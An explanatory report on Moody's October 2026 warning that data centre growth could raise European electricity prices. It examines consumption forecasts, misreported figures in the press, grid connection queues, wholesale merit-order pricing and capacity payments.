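# Data Centre Growth and Electricity Prices in Europe: The Moody's Warning of October 2026

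## What Moody's said, and what makes up an electricity bill

In October 2026 the credit rating agency Moody's warned that data centre growth in Europe could push up electricity prices and lead governments to intervene. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, including artificial intelligence (AI). In most large European countries, data centres use only a few per cent of electricity. Moody's expects that share to rise a good deal by 2035 and power companies to spend heavily on new plants and lines to meet the demand. Some of that cost could be added to the bills of households and firms that have nothing to do with data centres.

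Moody's is a rating agency, which means it judges how likely companies and governments are to repay their debts. It writes mainly for the banks and investors that lend to them. In the power sector, the borrowers include companies that generate electricity or run the grid. Moody's made electrification and data centre demand one of the four themes of its London conference, *European Utilities 2026*, to which it invited utility executives, infrastructure investors and policymakers. Its analysts have also told LNG Journal that regulators struggle to get grid investment built at an affordable cost, and that credit quality suffers if shareholders find the permitted returns too low. Household bills matter in this analysis because they provide much of the money that repays lenders.

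### The argument

The Register, a British technology news site, wrote about the Moody's report on 13 October 2026, and most later accounts rely on its article. The fullest of these, from the French technology site Clubic, says the European Union wants to more than triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years, with new sites in the Nordic countries and southern Europe. That will require more power plants and a larger grid. Grid companies come under financial strain first, because many regulators let them recover their spending only after a delay. The strain is greater for transmission operators, which run the long-distance high-voltage lines, than for distribution operators, which run the local grid. Data centre operators pay for their own connections but not for strengthening the wider grid.

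Moody's expects this spending, together with mismatches between supply and demand, to raise energy prices. Governments have shielded consumers from high prices before, and the agency thinks more of them will do so if data centres keep growing at the present pace. Possible measures include tax cuts, price caps and stricter conditions for new connections.

That last step is itself a risk for lenders. A price cap that protects households may also cut the income a utility uses to repay its debts, and a tax cut or subsidy moves the cost to the state's budget. This helps explain why a report for creditors dwells on what governments might do.

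The step from higher spending to higher prices is probably the weakest part of the argument. A new customer adds costs, but it also pays for the electricity and grid services it uses, and those payments can help cover costs that other customers would otherwise bear alone. Data centres are also only one reason grid companies are spending more, and this spending would be rising in much of Europe even if no new data centres were built. Phil Cope, a senior credit officer at Moody's, told LNG Journal that the grid must also connect more renewable plants and serve heat pumps and electric vehicles.

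### The figures, and what the press did to them

Uli Neiss (2026), writing for the German trade site Speicherguide, breaks down Moody's forecast by country. By 2035 data centres could use 30% of Ireland's electricity and 17% of the Netherlands'. Moody's expects a share of at least 5.7% in France and the United Kingdom. In 2025 the share was about 2.5% in many large European markets. Pixel Magazine's *Datacenters na Europa podem puxar pela fatura da luz até 2035* (2026) gives the same figures in Portuguese, and Clubic gives them in French. All three outlets cite The Register, so their agreement does not confirm the forecast.

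Ireland is unusual. Its data centres' share of the country's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, so a rise to 30% would be much slower than the growth so far. Irish officials expect a larger share than Moody's does. The Irish Times' *New data centres designed for AI* (2026) reports projections of about 35% by 2035, which were put to a parliamentary committee in September. Another rating agency, Morningstar DBRS, was more cautious than Moody's about growth in Europe. In its *2026 European Independent Power Sector Outlook*, published in January, it did not expect data centres to go significantly above 2% of demand in the medium term. The two agencies may be looking at different periods and areas, but their forecasts suggest different levels of urgency.

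The 17% figure is for the Netherlands, but several outlets misreported the place. TechRadar's *Data center boom across Europe could well lead to higher electricity prices* called it "the Northlands". The Czech magazine Computertrends then attributed the figure to Scandinavia, and the Romanian newspaper Monitorul de Galați attributed it to the Nordic countries. Neither names the outlet it worked from, but TechRadar's error is the likely origin.

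The mistake is easy to believe because the Nordic countries do attract data centres. KnowESG's *Europe Data Centres Turn to Nordic Countries as Sustainability Drives Expansion* describes an analysis, separate from the October report, in which Moody's found that these countries' cool climates reduce the energy and water that data centres need. The 17% figure is unrelated to that analysis.

Computertrends and Monitorul de Galați also present 5.7% as the forecast for all of Europe, although it is a minimum for two countries. Outlets differ on the starting figure of 2.5% too. TechRadar applies it to the entire continent, while Clubic and Pixel Magazine apply it to most large markets. *Grids for data centres*, from the energy think tank Ember, puts the 2024 share at 3% for Europe as a whole, 2% for France, 4% for Germany and the United Kingdom, and 7% for the Netherlands. By those figures, 2.5%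 is slightly low for the continent and can only be a rough middle value for the large markets.

The 2.5% and 5.7% figures cover different areas, so comparing them does not show that Europe's share will more than double, and Moody's is not reported to have forecast that. Reaching the 5.7% minimum would also require a much larger increase in some countries than in others. Measured from Ember's figures, France's share would nearly triple, while Britain's would grow by a little under half.

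### A warning without a price

None of these outlets reports a Moody's forecast of how much European prices would rise. TechRadar writes of "imminent price hikes" but gives no amount or date. According to these reports, Moody's thinks that the new data centres make price rises more likely and that governments may react.

Moody's did estimate a cost for the United States a month earlier. Income Magazine's *Boom-ul AI în SUA va necesita investiții de 110 miliarde de dolari*, a Romanian article relaying Bloomberg, reports that the agency expects American data centres to need 45 gigawatts of new power plants by 2030, at a cost of $110 billion. This could add $25 billion to $30 billion a year to the country's electricity costs. Ryan Wobbrock, a vice-president at Moody's, said that how these costs reach consumers will depend on how each region sets its tariffs and divides costs among customers.

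That estimate uses gigawatts (GW), which measure power at a given moment, and terawatt-hours (TWh), which measure energy over time. One GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. The American estimate rests on an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres there will use 426 TWh in 2030, equal to a steady draw of about 49 GW. Household bills use the kilowatt-hour (kWh), which is one billionth of a TWh.

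The 426 TWh would be about a tenth of all American electricity use. If all American customers shared the extra $25 billion to $30 billion in proportion to their consumption, each kWh would cost roughly 0.6 to 0.7 cents more. This figure is a poor guide to Europe, because more than 30 of the 45 GW would be gas plants, and the costs and the rules for sharing them differ. The European warning includes no estimate of this kind.

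### What power companies stand to gain

The growth that Moody's warns about could also benefit the utilities it rates. For two decades, many European utilities' electricity sales barely grew from year to year, so they welcome large customers that run day and night. TechRadar reports that utilities could invest the extra revenue in new transmission and generation, including clean sources. Some are building data centres on the sites of old fossil-fuel power stations, which already have high-capacity grid connections, and others are partnering with developers to build and supply new sites.

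S&P Global (2025) reported that the French utility EDF agreed with the company OpCore in November 2025 on a €4 billion data centre at a closed coal plant southeast of Paris. Engie, another French utility, had by then signed power purchase agreements with technology companies for 5 GW. In these long-term contracts, a user buys the output of particular plants, usually wind or solar.

Reusing an old connection can avoid part of the grid spending on which Moody's argument depends, but such sites are limited in number and not always where developers want to build. The revenue from data centres is also uncertain. Monitorul de Galați asks who would bear the loss if the AI boom ended before the investments had paid off. A half-empty data centre buys less electricity, but the grid company still has to pay for the line it built to connect the site.

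### The parts of a household bill

Whether any of this affects what a household pays depends on which part of its electricity bill changes. Bills in Europe have three main parts. The supplier, the company the household has a contract with, usually collects all three and passes much of the money on.

| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Who receives the money | How a data centre could change it for a neighbour |
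|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself, plus the supplier's costs and profit | Generators and the supplier | Its demand can change the wholesale price |
| Network charges | Power lines and substations | Distribution and transmission operators | It can make new grid necessary, but it also pays towards the existing grid |
| Taxes and levies | The state budget and energy policy schemes | The state, or the body that runs a scheme | Its own payments can spread the cost of a scheme more widely, and governments may cut taxes if prices rise |

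The wholesale price is what generators charge suppliers and large users for electricity. It changes every hour or more often. Network charges change more slowly because a regulator decides how much each grid company may collect in a year. Households pay for both the local grid and the high-voltage grid that supplies it. ENTSO-E, the association of the transmission operators that run the high-voltage grid, has 40 members from 36 countries, according to its report *Data centres and the power system* (2026).

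The average EU household paid €0.28 per kWh for electricity in the first half of 2026, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices ease in 2026 but remain elevated after energy crisis*. Taxes and levies made up 28.4% of this, or about 8 cents. Energy and network charges made up the rest, about 20 cents.

The average EU electricity price rose from 28.79 to 28.96 cents per kWh between the first and second halves of 2025. The Brussels Times' *Stark gaps in EU household energy costs as taxes take bigger slice* links the rise to taxes and levies, which went from 8.04 to 8.37 cents. The energy and network parts together fell from 20.75 to 20.59 cents, so it would have been a mistake to blame data centres for the higher bill.

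Comparisons between countries need the same care, because fuel costs, taxes and the end of government support can all move a national price by more than a new group of customers does. Ireland, with by far the largest share of data centres among the countries in Moody's reported forecast, had the highest household price in the EU in the first half of 2026, at €0.39 per kWh, up 19.8% in a year. That alone is little evidence that data centres raised the price, since Romania, which is not in the forecast, had a rise of 51.6% over the same period.

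Households spent an average of €840 on electricity in 2025, according to *European retail markets for electricity and gas* (2026) by ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency. At that year's average price, this buys roughly 2,900 kWh, so one extra cent per kWh would cost the average household about €29 a year, or some 3.5% of its bill. Wholesale prices are usually quoted in euros per megawatt-hour, which is 1,000 kWh. A wholesale rise of €10 per megawatt-hour has about the same effect if suppliers pass it on in full. The increase is harder on poorer households and in countries where electricity takes a larger share of income. ACER found that household spending on electricity ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% of national median income.

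Most households would not notice a change in the wholesale price immediately. Only 7% of EU households have contracts whose price closely follows the market, and in nine countries more than 80% have fixed-term, fixed-price contracts. When such a contract ends, the supplier sets the next price based on what it then expects to pay for electricity. Because European countries trade power with each other, a data centre may also affect the energy part of bills in a neighbouring country whose grid company has never built anything for it.

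Network charges depend much more on national rules. Households do not normally pay for grid reinforcement in a neighbouring country, but they may help pay for a substation hundreds of kilometres away in their own. ACER expects the network part of bills to grow as grid investment grows, whatever the reason for it.

Taxes and levies are the least direct way data centres affect bills. Some countries use levies to pay power plants or batteries to be available when demand is high, and a large new user can increase how much of this backup a country needs. But if a levy has to raise a fixed sum, a new customer that pays it reduces what the others have to pay. Governments can change this part of the bill fastest because they set the taxes themselves, but a tax cut does not change the cost of the electricity or the grid.

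## How much electricity Europe's data centres use and may use by 2035

Moody's warning starts from rising demand, but current demand is itself uncertain, with recent estimates ranging from about 70 to 120 TWh a year. Operators have to report on their sites to the European Commission. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and others successfully lobbied the Commission to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. Analysts therefore have to estimate the total from the data available to them.

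Ireland is an exception, because its statistics office publishes metered figures. Business News This Week's *Ireland Data Centre Expansion* reports that data centres there used 7.7 TWh in 2025, 10% more than the year before. The metered figures also allow a rough check on the estimates. *Data centres*, a forecast by the market analysis company ICIS, put data centres at 18% of Irish consumption in 2024, while the metered share was 22%. Different definitions of total consumption may explain part of that gap, but estimates could be off by a few percentage points even in the country with the best data.

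### From gigawatts to terawatt-hours

A common way to estimate consumption is to start from capacity:

electricity used in a year (TWh) = capacity (GW) × 8.76 × load factor

The load factor is the average power a site draws divided by the maximum it could draw. A data centre that could draw 100 megawatts (MW) but averages 60 MW has a load factor of 0.6.

ABC Color's *Expansión de centros de datos en la UE puede afectar seguridad energética* (2026) reports that Beyond Fossil Fuels, a campaign network that wants the EU to halt new data centres for large technology companies, uses a baseline of 16.8 GW and 119.4 TWh. Data centres drawing 16.8 GW all year would use about 147 TWh, so the baseline implies a load factor of 0.81. At a load factor of 0.6 they would use 88 TWh, and at 0.5 they would use 74 TWh. The difference between 119 and 74 TWh is more than twice ICIS's estimate of what all of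 Germany's data centres use.

ICIS gives a load factor of 80–90% and describes demand as nearly flat through the day and the year. But a site can draw the same power every hour and still use only half of its connection. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in its commentary *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) that new data centres may take several years to fill with servers, and that the servers do not usually reach their rated maximum. The IEA adds in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that developers also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at first.

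Lower values fit this better. *How to incentivise flexibility in European data centres* (2026), by the energy consultancy LCP Delta, assumes that sites used 37% of their connection capacity in 2024 and will use 48% in 2030. The IEA's worldwide figures give a similar load factor of 0.46, based on consumption of 485 TWh in 2025 and the 120 GW of capacity reported in TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The true value is probably a little higher, because the capacity figure is from late 2026, when there were more data centres than in 2025.

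Capacity estimates disagree partly because a figure may cover only the servers and other computing equipment, or it may include cooling and everything else in the building. The ratio of the whole building's power use to that of the computing equipment is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and the European average is about 1.5. ICIS puts Europe's capacity at 9.2 GW, which would use 81 TWh a year at full load. That is less than the 96 TWh ICIS estimates data centres use, so the 9.2 GW must leave out cooling. With a PUE of 1.5, the total capacity is 13.8 GW and the load factor is 0.79.

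ENTSO-E counts 12.7 GW of computing power, or about 19 GW with cooling, and puts consumption at 87 TWh in 2024, which implies a load factor of 0.52. The ENTSO-E and ICIS totals are close because ICIS combines a small capacity with a high load factor and ENTSO-E does the reverse. Beyond Fossil Fuels combines a high load factor with a fairly large capacity, so its total for the EU alone is much higher.

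That total is probably too high. The European Commission (2025) puts the EU's consumption at 70 TWh in 2024. ENTSO-E's figures give a similar result. The EU accounts for 9.9 of its 12.7 GW, and applying that share to 87 TWh gives 68 TWh. Growth since 2024 cannot easily explain the difference, because even two years at 2025's worldwide growth rate of 17% would raise consumption from 70 TWh to only 96 TWh.

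### The forecasts side by side

The table shows the main estimates in TWh a year. Ember takes its figures from ICIS, so the two count as one forecast.

| Source | Area | Recent use | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ember, from ICIS | EU, UK, Norway, Switzerland | 96 (2024) | 168 | 236 |
| ENTSO-E | Europe | 87 (2024) | at least 134 | 199–254 |
| LCP Delta | Europe | 71 (2024) | 161 | no figure |
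| European Commission | EU | 70 (2024) | 115 | no figure |
| Beyond Fossil Fuels, in ABC Color | EU | 119 (2026) | 358 by 2032, if capacity triples | no figure |

For Europe, the IEA forecasts only data centre capacity, which it expects to grow by 70% between 2024 and 2030. If consumption grew at the same rate from ICIS's starting point, it would reach 163 TWh, close to ICIS's forecast. ENTSO-E expects growth of more than 50% between 2025 and 2030. The IEA's newest worldwide forecast, from November 2026, is 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is slightly above the 950 TWh it projected earlier in the year.

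The estimates differ partly because they cover different countries. The Commission's figures leave out the United Kingdom, which uses 13 TWh by ICIS's estimate, as well as Norway and Switzerland. Analysts also differ on which buildings to include. Blackburne and Dlin (2025) report a forecast by 451 Research, part of S&P Global, that includes cryptocurrency mining. It puts European data centre demand at 24.8 GW at the end of 2024 and 45.6 GW in 2030. Four months earlier, S&P Global (2025) had published figures of 18.7 GW and 36 GW from the same research group for the same countries. Construction in 2025 could not have changed the total for 2024, so the increase of about a third in that figure must come from a revised count or method.

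Forecasts of consumption, like estimates of current consumption, depend heavily on how much of their connections data centres are assumed to use. LCP Delta expects capacity to grow by 73% by 2030 but consumption to grow by 127%, because it also expects sites to use more of their connections. If the load factor stayed at 37%, consumption in 2030 would be about 123 TWh instead of the forecast 161 TWh. Over 40% of the forecast growth therefore depends on this heavier use rather than on new capacity.

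Better equipment slows the growth in electricity use. ICIS expects the average PUE to fall from 1.5 to 1.35 by 2035. Without that improvement, its forecast of 236 TWh would be about 262 TWh. Efficiency gains from chips and software are harder to predict. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year recently, but that people are also turning to tasks such as video generation, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% worldwide in 2025. Because efficiency is changing so quickly, any forecast for 2035 could be much too high or much too low.

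Earlier high forecasts have not been accurate. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2024) cited a projection that EU data centres would use 150 TWh by 2026. The group's current baseline of 119 TWh is a fifth lower, and the Commission's figure for 2024 is less than half the projection. Desmarais (2025) reports that the same group later estimated use of up to 287 TWh by 2030, 70% above ICIS's forecast for that year.

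Morningstar DBRS's *2026 European Independent Power Sector Outlook* gives a share of about 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. ICIS already put the share at 3.1% in 2024, and even LCP Delta's 71 TWh would be about 2.3% of the European total that ICIS uses. The 2% makes sense only with a narrower definition of data centres or a lower estimate of their current use.

### Where the 5.7% may come from

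ICIS expects data centres to use 5.7% of Europe's electricity in 2035. Moody's reported minimum for France and the United Kingdom is also 5.7%, but Clubic's *L'IA va-t-elle faire grimper la facture d'électricité en Europe ?* gives no source for that figure.

The Moody's and ICIS figures probably have a common origin. Separate national forecasts would be unlikely to produce the same minimum for two countries when one starts from 2% and the other from 4%. The wording would make sense if Moody's took the European average from ICIS and expected both countries to reach or exceed it. In that case, Computertrends' *Rozmach datových center by v Evropě mohl zdražit elektřinu* was not far wrong to apply the figure to the whole continent. However, the starting points differ, with ICIS giving 3.1% for Europe in 2024 and Moody's about 2.5% for most large markets in 2025.

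If the number comes from ICIS, then Moody's and Ember do not independently confirm each other, and Moody's was using a forecast more than a year old. The share also depends on how much electricity everyone else uses. ICIS's percentages imply that total European demand will grow by about a third, from roughly 3,100 TWh in 2024 to 4,100 TWh in 2035. If heat pumps and electric cars spread slowly and total demand stayed at its 2024 level, the same 236 TWh for data centres would be a larger share, 7.6%.

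### The tripling goal and the queue for connections

In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. It wants Europe to have a larger share of the AI industry and to depend less on foreign technology companies. Europe's share of the world's data centre capacity fell from more than 25% in 2015 to 15% in 2024, according to the IEA. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to speed up permits and make land, energy and finance easier to obtain.

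Most forecasters expect the EU to miss the goal. Ember compared projections from ICIS, the IEA, the International Monetary Fund and the consultancy McKinsey, and concluded that capacity is more likely to double by 2030. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that capacity is expected to grow from 12 GW in 2025 to 28 GW in 2030, a factor of 2.3. ICIS forecasts that capacity in the wider European area will not come close to tripling until 2035. Germany also has a national goal, which the Dutch bank Rabobank describes as a doubling by 2030.

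Campaigners question whether Europe needs the capacity. *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Commission has not justified the goal and that many existing data centres are underused. The low load factors give some support to the claim of underuse, but a site may use only half its connection because it is new and still filling up, or because it keeps capacity in reserve.

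Electricity consumption may not triple even if capacity does. Beyond Fossil Fuels gets 358 TWh by tripling its baseline, which assumes that the load factor stays at 0.81 and efficiency doesn't improve. With ENTSO-E's load factor of about 0.52, three times 16.8 GW would use roughly 230 TWh. The Capital's *Infrastructura pentru inteligență artificială pune presiune pe rețeaua de electricitate în UE* reports Beyond Fossil Fuels' estimate that tripling would add €73 billion in energy costs, which depends on the same assumptions as the 358 TWh figure.

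Lists of planned projects give far larger numbers than any of these forecasts. Schmidt and Joyner, writing for the journalists' group Investigate Europe, examined about 2,900 active and planned sites in 32 countries. They estimate that European data centres use 77 TWh a year now and could use up to 733 TWh if companies built every planned site in full. That would be nearly a quarter of all the electricity Europe uses today. The IEA's list, from a year earlier, was much shorter and would have added 130% to existing capacity.

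In the United Kingdom, power requests for about 140 proposed data centres total 50 GW, according to the engineering institution IET. This is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand and over ten times the 4.7 GW of data centre capacity that 451 Research counts there now. Planned capacity in Denmark and Finland also far exceeds the peak demand their grids can support, and the IEA expects that some of it will never be built.

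Requests run far ahead of construction partly because some developers apply for connections in more than one place for the same project, and others apply without a firm plan to build. Clubic reports that a growing number of transmission operators require financial guarantees to deter both practices. Projects have also become larger. The average planned data centre has more than three times the capacity of the average existing one in the Netherlands, and seven times in Spain. Applications to Terna, the Italian transmission operator, average more than 140 MW each.

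Belgian grid companies reported a sharp increase in applications for very large connections in Flanders, and Ember links the increase to the lack of grid capacity in the Netherlands and Germany. A developer who cannot connect near Amsterdam may apply in Belgium, and both countries may then count the project as future demand.

Genuine projects also have to wait. A data centre takes one or two years to build, but a grid connection in the main hubs takes seven to ten years on average. Euronews (2026) reports waits of up to 13 years in the most crowded places. A developer who joined a seven-year queue in 2026 would get power in 2033, too late to affect consumption in 2030. Forecasts that account for grid limits are therefore much lower than those that add up announced projects. This gap makes planning difficult for grid companies, which must decide what to build years before they know which applicants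 will go ahead.

### Where the demand is

Data centres' electricity use varies widely between European countries. Germany's data centres used the most in 2024, at almost 21 TWh, followed by Britain's at 13 TWh and France's at 11 TWh. All three countries have large power systems, so data centres take only a few per cent of their electricity. The share is much higher in the Netherlands and Ireland, which have much smaller systems.

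Data centres are even more concentrated within countries. The traditional hubs are Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin, which the industry calls FLAP-D. In 2023 data centres used between 33% and 42% of all electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, and almost 80% in Dublin. Ember puts 62% of European data centre capacity in the FLAP-D markets, and expects this share to fall to 55% by 2030 and 51% by 2035. ICIS also gives a figure of 62%, but for the share of European data centres' electricity use that takes place in Germany, Britain, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. Ember's figure therefore most likely covers the five countries, not just the cities.

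Growth is moving elsewhere because the hubs have run short of grid capacity. Dublin and Amsterdam have both paused new projects in recent years. Ember expects data centre demand to rise by 55% in the FLAP-D markets by 2030 and by 110% in the rest of Europe. Given current demand, that means about 33 TWh of extra demand in the FLAP-D markets and 40 TWh elsewhere, so the FLAP-D markets will still have to supply much more power. Developers would like to build even more there. According to the IEA, most of the capacity they have announced is for existing hubs.

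The Nordic countries have cheap hydropower, relatively uncongested grids and a cold climate. ICIS estimates that data centres there can use outside air for cooling up to 95% of the time. Ember expects demand in Sweden, Norway and Denmark to triple by 2030. Denmark's transmission operator built high-voltage substations early to attract data centres, and capacity grew by 26% a year for five years. But parts of the Danish grid are now filling up, and Ember expects growth to slow to 12% a year.

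In the south, 451 Research counts 1.8 GW of demand in Italy and 1.6 GW in Spain, more than in any Nordic country. It expects capacity in Madrid and Milan to grow by over 15% a year until 2030. Undersea cables connect Spain and Portugal to other continents, but KnowESG reports that Moody's thinks water shortages could limit building in parts of Spain and northern Italy. In a smaller country, a single project can greatly increase demand. One campus at Sines in Portugal is planned to reach 1.2 GW, and at a load factor of 0.6 it would use about 6 TWh a year, nearly as much as all of Ireland's data centres used in 2024.

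### Growth against Europe's total demand

The expected growth is modest for Europe as a whole. ICIS forecasts that data centres will use 72 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, which adds about 0.4% a year to total European demand. It expects electric vehicles to add 67 TWh and industry 80 TWh. Data centres account for 14% of the 515 TWh increase across all uses. The IEA puts their share of demand growth in the EU at 10%.

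Europe has also lost electricity demand. EU consumption rose by less than 1% in 2025, and in *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* the IEA does not expect it to return to its 2021 level before 2028, even with growth of about 2% a year. German industry has lost more demand than the 31 TWh consumed in all of Ireland, where data centres have grown fastest, Jan-Phillip Kock of the renewable energy company Encavis told a conference in early 2025, according to PV Tech's *Data centres will be one part of 'moderate' electricity demand growth*.

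At that scale, many new data centres would only replace consumption that has disappeared, though not necessarily in the same place. Power stations that used to supply a closed factory can supply a data centre in another part of the country if the lines between them have enough capacity. But the data centre can use the factory's old substation only if it is built nearby.

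## How new demand changes wholesale electricity prices

How a new data centre affects the wholesale price of electricity depends on which power plants supply it. If wind farms or nuclear reactors have output to spare, the price barely changes. If only a gas plant can meet the extra demand, the price can rise for every buyer in the market, including those far from the data centre.

### The merit order

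A daily auction sets Europe's main reference price for electricity for each quarter-hour of the following day. Each generator offers an amount of electricity at the lowest price it would accept. The power exchange ranks these offers from cheapest to most expensive, a ranking called the merit order, and accepts them in turn until supply meets demand. The last plant accepted is the price-setting plant, and every accepted generator receives that plant's price.

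Wind, solar and hydropower come first because they cost almost nothing to run. The energy data company Montel (2025) ranks nuclear, lignite and coal next, followed by gas, oil and the plants that run only at peak times.

Suppose that in one quarter-hour, wind farms offer 30 GW at €5 per megawatt-hour (MWh), nuclear reactors offer 10 GW at €20, and gas plants offer 20 GW at €100. If demand is 38 GW, the reactors set the price at €20. If demand rises to 41 GW, gas plants supply the last 1 GW, and their €100 offer sets the price buyers pay for all 41 GW.

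Paying each generator only what it asked for would probably not save much, because wind farm owners would then guess the gas plants' price and ask for slightly less. Under the present system, the most expensive unit sets a single price for all generators. In a paper for the industry federation Eurelectric, the economist Lion Hirth argues that this is normal for commodities and that changing it could increase costs for consumers, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *There is no power price crisis in Europe* (2026).

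Gas influences electricity prices far out of proportion to its share of generation. Renewables supplied about 47% of the EU's electricity in 2025, nearly three times as much as gas. Yet gas prices caused 85% of Europe's power price surge in 2022, according to a study cited by Austria's central bank (OeNB, 2026).

Analysts disagree about how often gas sets the price in Germany. The consultancy Energy Aspects estimates that it did so about 55% of the time in 2025 and expects almost 85% by 2028. ICIS expects a rise from about 45% to only 50%, according to Energy Connects' *German Power Prices to Stay High as Link to Gas Seen Stronger*. If gas already sets the price in 85% of hours, new demand from data centres can add few more such hours, though it may still bring less efficient gas plants into use.

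### Why constant demand matters

Norwegian data centres use slightly less power at around 04:00, but their consumption does not respond to price, the grid data provider Elhub told Argus (*Nordic data centres to support power demand growth*, 2026). Such a load raises demand in every hour of the year. In some hours, cheap plants were previously just enough to meet demand, but now a gas plant has to run as well.

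A data centre also buys power when it is most expensive. In May and June 2026, European prices averaged about €56 per MWh in the daytime, when solar output was high, and €122 before 09:00 and after 18:00, New Energy World reports. A site with constant demand would have paid about €97 on average. Compared with a year earlier, gas generation rose by 1% in the sunny hours and by 15% in the other hours. Daily price swings in 2025 were already about five times those of 2020, according to ACER's *Key developments in EU electricity and gas markets* (2026).

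### A worked example

A simplified market shows what this can do to a household bill. Suppose cheap plants set the price at €20 per MWh in 40% of hours and gas plants set it at €100 in the other 60%. The average price is:

0.4 × €20 + 0.6 × €100 = €68

A group of data centres then opens, and their constant demand means that gas sets the price in 70% of hours:

0.3 × €20 + 0.7 × €100 = €76

The average price has risen by €8 per MWh, or 0.8 cents per kWh. A home that uses 3,600 kWh a year pays about €29 more if its supplier passes on the full increase.

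If investors then build enough cheap plants to bring the gas hours back to 60%, the average price returns to €68, even though the data centres are still running. If the new plants reduce the gas hours to 55%, the price falls to €64, below where it started.

New demand raises other customers' bills most when gas is expensive. At a gas-plant price of €150, the same shift from 60% to 70% of hours raises the average price from €98 to €111, and the home pays about €47 more.

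Most of that extra money goes to the owners of cheap plants rather than to fuel. In the hours when gas plants replace cheap plants in setting the price, the cheap plants produce as much as before, but their owners receive €100 per MWh instead of €20. If existing customers use 100 TWh a year, spread evenly over the hours, they pay €800 million more, nearly all of which goes to these owners, including utilities that Moody's rates.

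Real markets have many more than two prices. When supply is very tight, the price can rise well above the running cost of a gas plant, and even a small additional load can then add substantially to everyone's costs.

### New power plants

In the short run, new demand raises prices because more expensive power plants have to run more often. In the long run, higher prices encourage investors to build new plants, which push prices back down. Whether households pay more, and for how long, depends on how soon the new plants start running after demand rises. *AI for AI* (2026), which models the Texas market, found that prices roughly double within a decade if no new supply is added, but assuming no new supply is extreme.

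There is good evidence that new supply lowers electricity prices in Europe. The consultancy Baringa estimated that wholesale prices in the summer of 2026 would have been 30% higher without the solar capacity Europe had added since 2021, according to Calea Europeană's *Prețul electricității cu livrare la iarnă în Europa crește puternic*. According to an analysis reported in Murray's *Study*, wind farms lowered British day-ahead prices by about a third in 2025.

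New plants help most if they produce power in the hours when gas would otherwise set the price. Solar panels do little to meet a data centre's demand on a winter evening unless batteries store some of their output. Bulgaria had almost no batteries in 2024, and its hourly prices were 21.2% above the European average. By 2026 the gap was under 9%, according to newmoney's *Το ρεύμα άντεξε στο σοκ του αερίου*, a Greek account of Eurelectric's annual review. Eurelectric credits storage for the narrower gap, although other changes in the Bulgarian market could have contributed.

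Wind and solar developers in Europe often need a long-term buyer before they can borrow, and then a permit and a grid connection. These steps slow new supply and usually take longer than building a data centre. Norway has built almost no new wind power recently, and its energy regulator, NVE (2026), expects little new generation of any kind in the next few years.

Uncertain demand can also delay investment, because a company that builds a wind farm to supply planned data centres will have to sell the electricity at a lower price if they do not open. The EU is also short of its goal of 200 GW of large-scale storage for 2030, with about 64 GW in 2025 and another 78 GW planned, according to RTP's *Preço da eletricidade na UE sobe 22,8% desde fevereiro. Gás aumenta 88,4%*. Eurelectric wants governments to issue permits faster, which would also benefit its members.

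### When a power purchase agreement helps other customers

Technology companies often say they cover their electricity use with power purchase agreements. These contracts guarantee the developer of a wind or solar farm an income and give the buyer a predictable price. According to FTI Consulting, they are easier to find in Spain and the Nordic countries than in Germany, where subsidies distort the market.

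An agreement lowers prices for other customers only if it causes someone to build a plant that would not otherwise exist. If a data centre signs a contract with an existing wind farm, the wind farm's output does not change. The same plants must meet a larger demand, so in the worked example gas still sets the price in 70% of hours. The same is true of a contract with a new wind farm that its developer would have built anyway with state support.

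Even a contract for a new plant may not cover every hour. A data centre that draws a constant 100 MW uses 876 GWh a year. A wind farm that averages a third of its maximum output would need a capacity of about 300 MW to produce the same amount. On a windy night it would supply up to 200 MW more than the data centre uses, which lowers prices for others. On a still evening the data centre would draw its 100 MW from other plants, often gas. A company can therefore buy as much wind power as it uses in a year and still raise prices when there is little wind.

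### Capacity payments

Data centres can also raise bills without changing the wholesale price, through the levies that pay for backup plants and batteries. OeNB notes that these capacity payments are separate from the merit order.

A data centre with constant demand adds its full demand to the peak, so the country has to buy more capacity. If it buys that capacity in an auction, the price of all capacity may rise. Suppose a country needs 50 GW and pays €30,000 per MW a year, or €1.5 billion in total. New data centres raise the need to 51 GW, and the more expensive plants needed to meet it raise the price to €36,000. The total is now €1.84 billion. If the data centres pay in proportion to their demand, they pay €36 million, and everyone else pays €300 million more than before.

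If new demand leaves the auction price unchanged, other customers pay nothing extra. The effect on price depends on how many spare plants can still enter the auction at a low price. In the United States, data centres were the main cause of a record rise in capacity prices in PJM, the country's largest power market, according to *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026). A data centre that can use less power at peak times adds less to capacity costs.

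### Aurora's study of Great Britain

The consultancy Aurora Energy Research examined both demand and supply in a June 2025 study of Great Britain. It found that if data centres, generators and grid companies do not coordinate their plans, power-sector emissions could rise by 14% and wholesale prices would go up, since fossil-fuel plants, mostly gas, would have to run more. Aurora's announcement gives no figure for the price rise, so the study supports the direction of the price change Moody's describes but not its size.

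Aurora estimates that, with better coordination, data centre demand could support £35 billion of investment in low-carbon power and about 5 GW of data centres over the following decade. Britain often has to pay Scottish wind farms to reduce output because the lines to the south are full. Building data centres in places like Scotland instead of around London could cut wasted wind power and the cost of balancing the grid by up to 9%. The benefit shrinks after 2035, when grid companies expect to have finished new lines.

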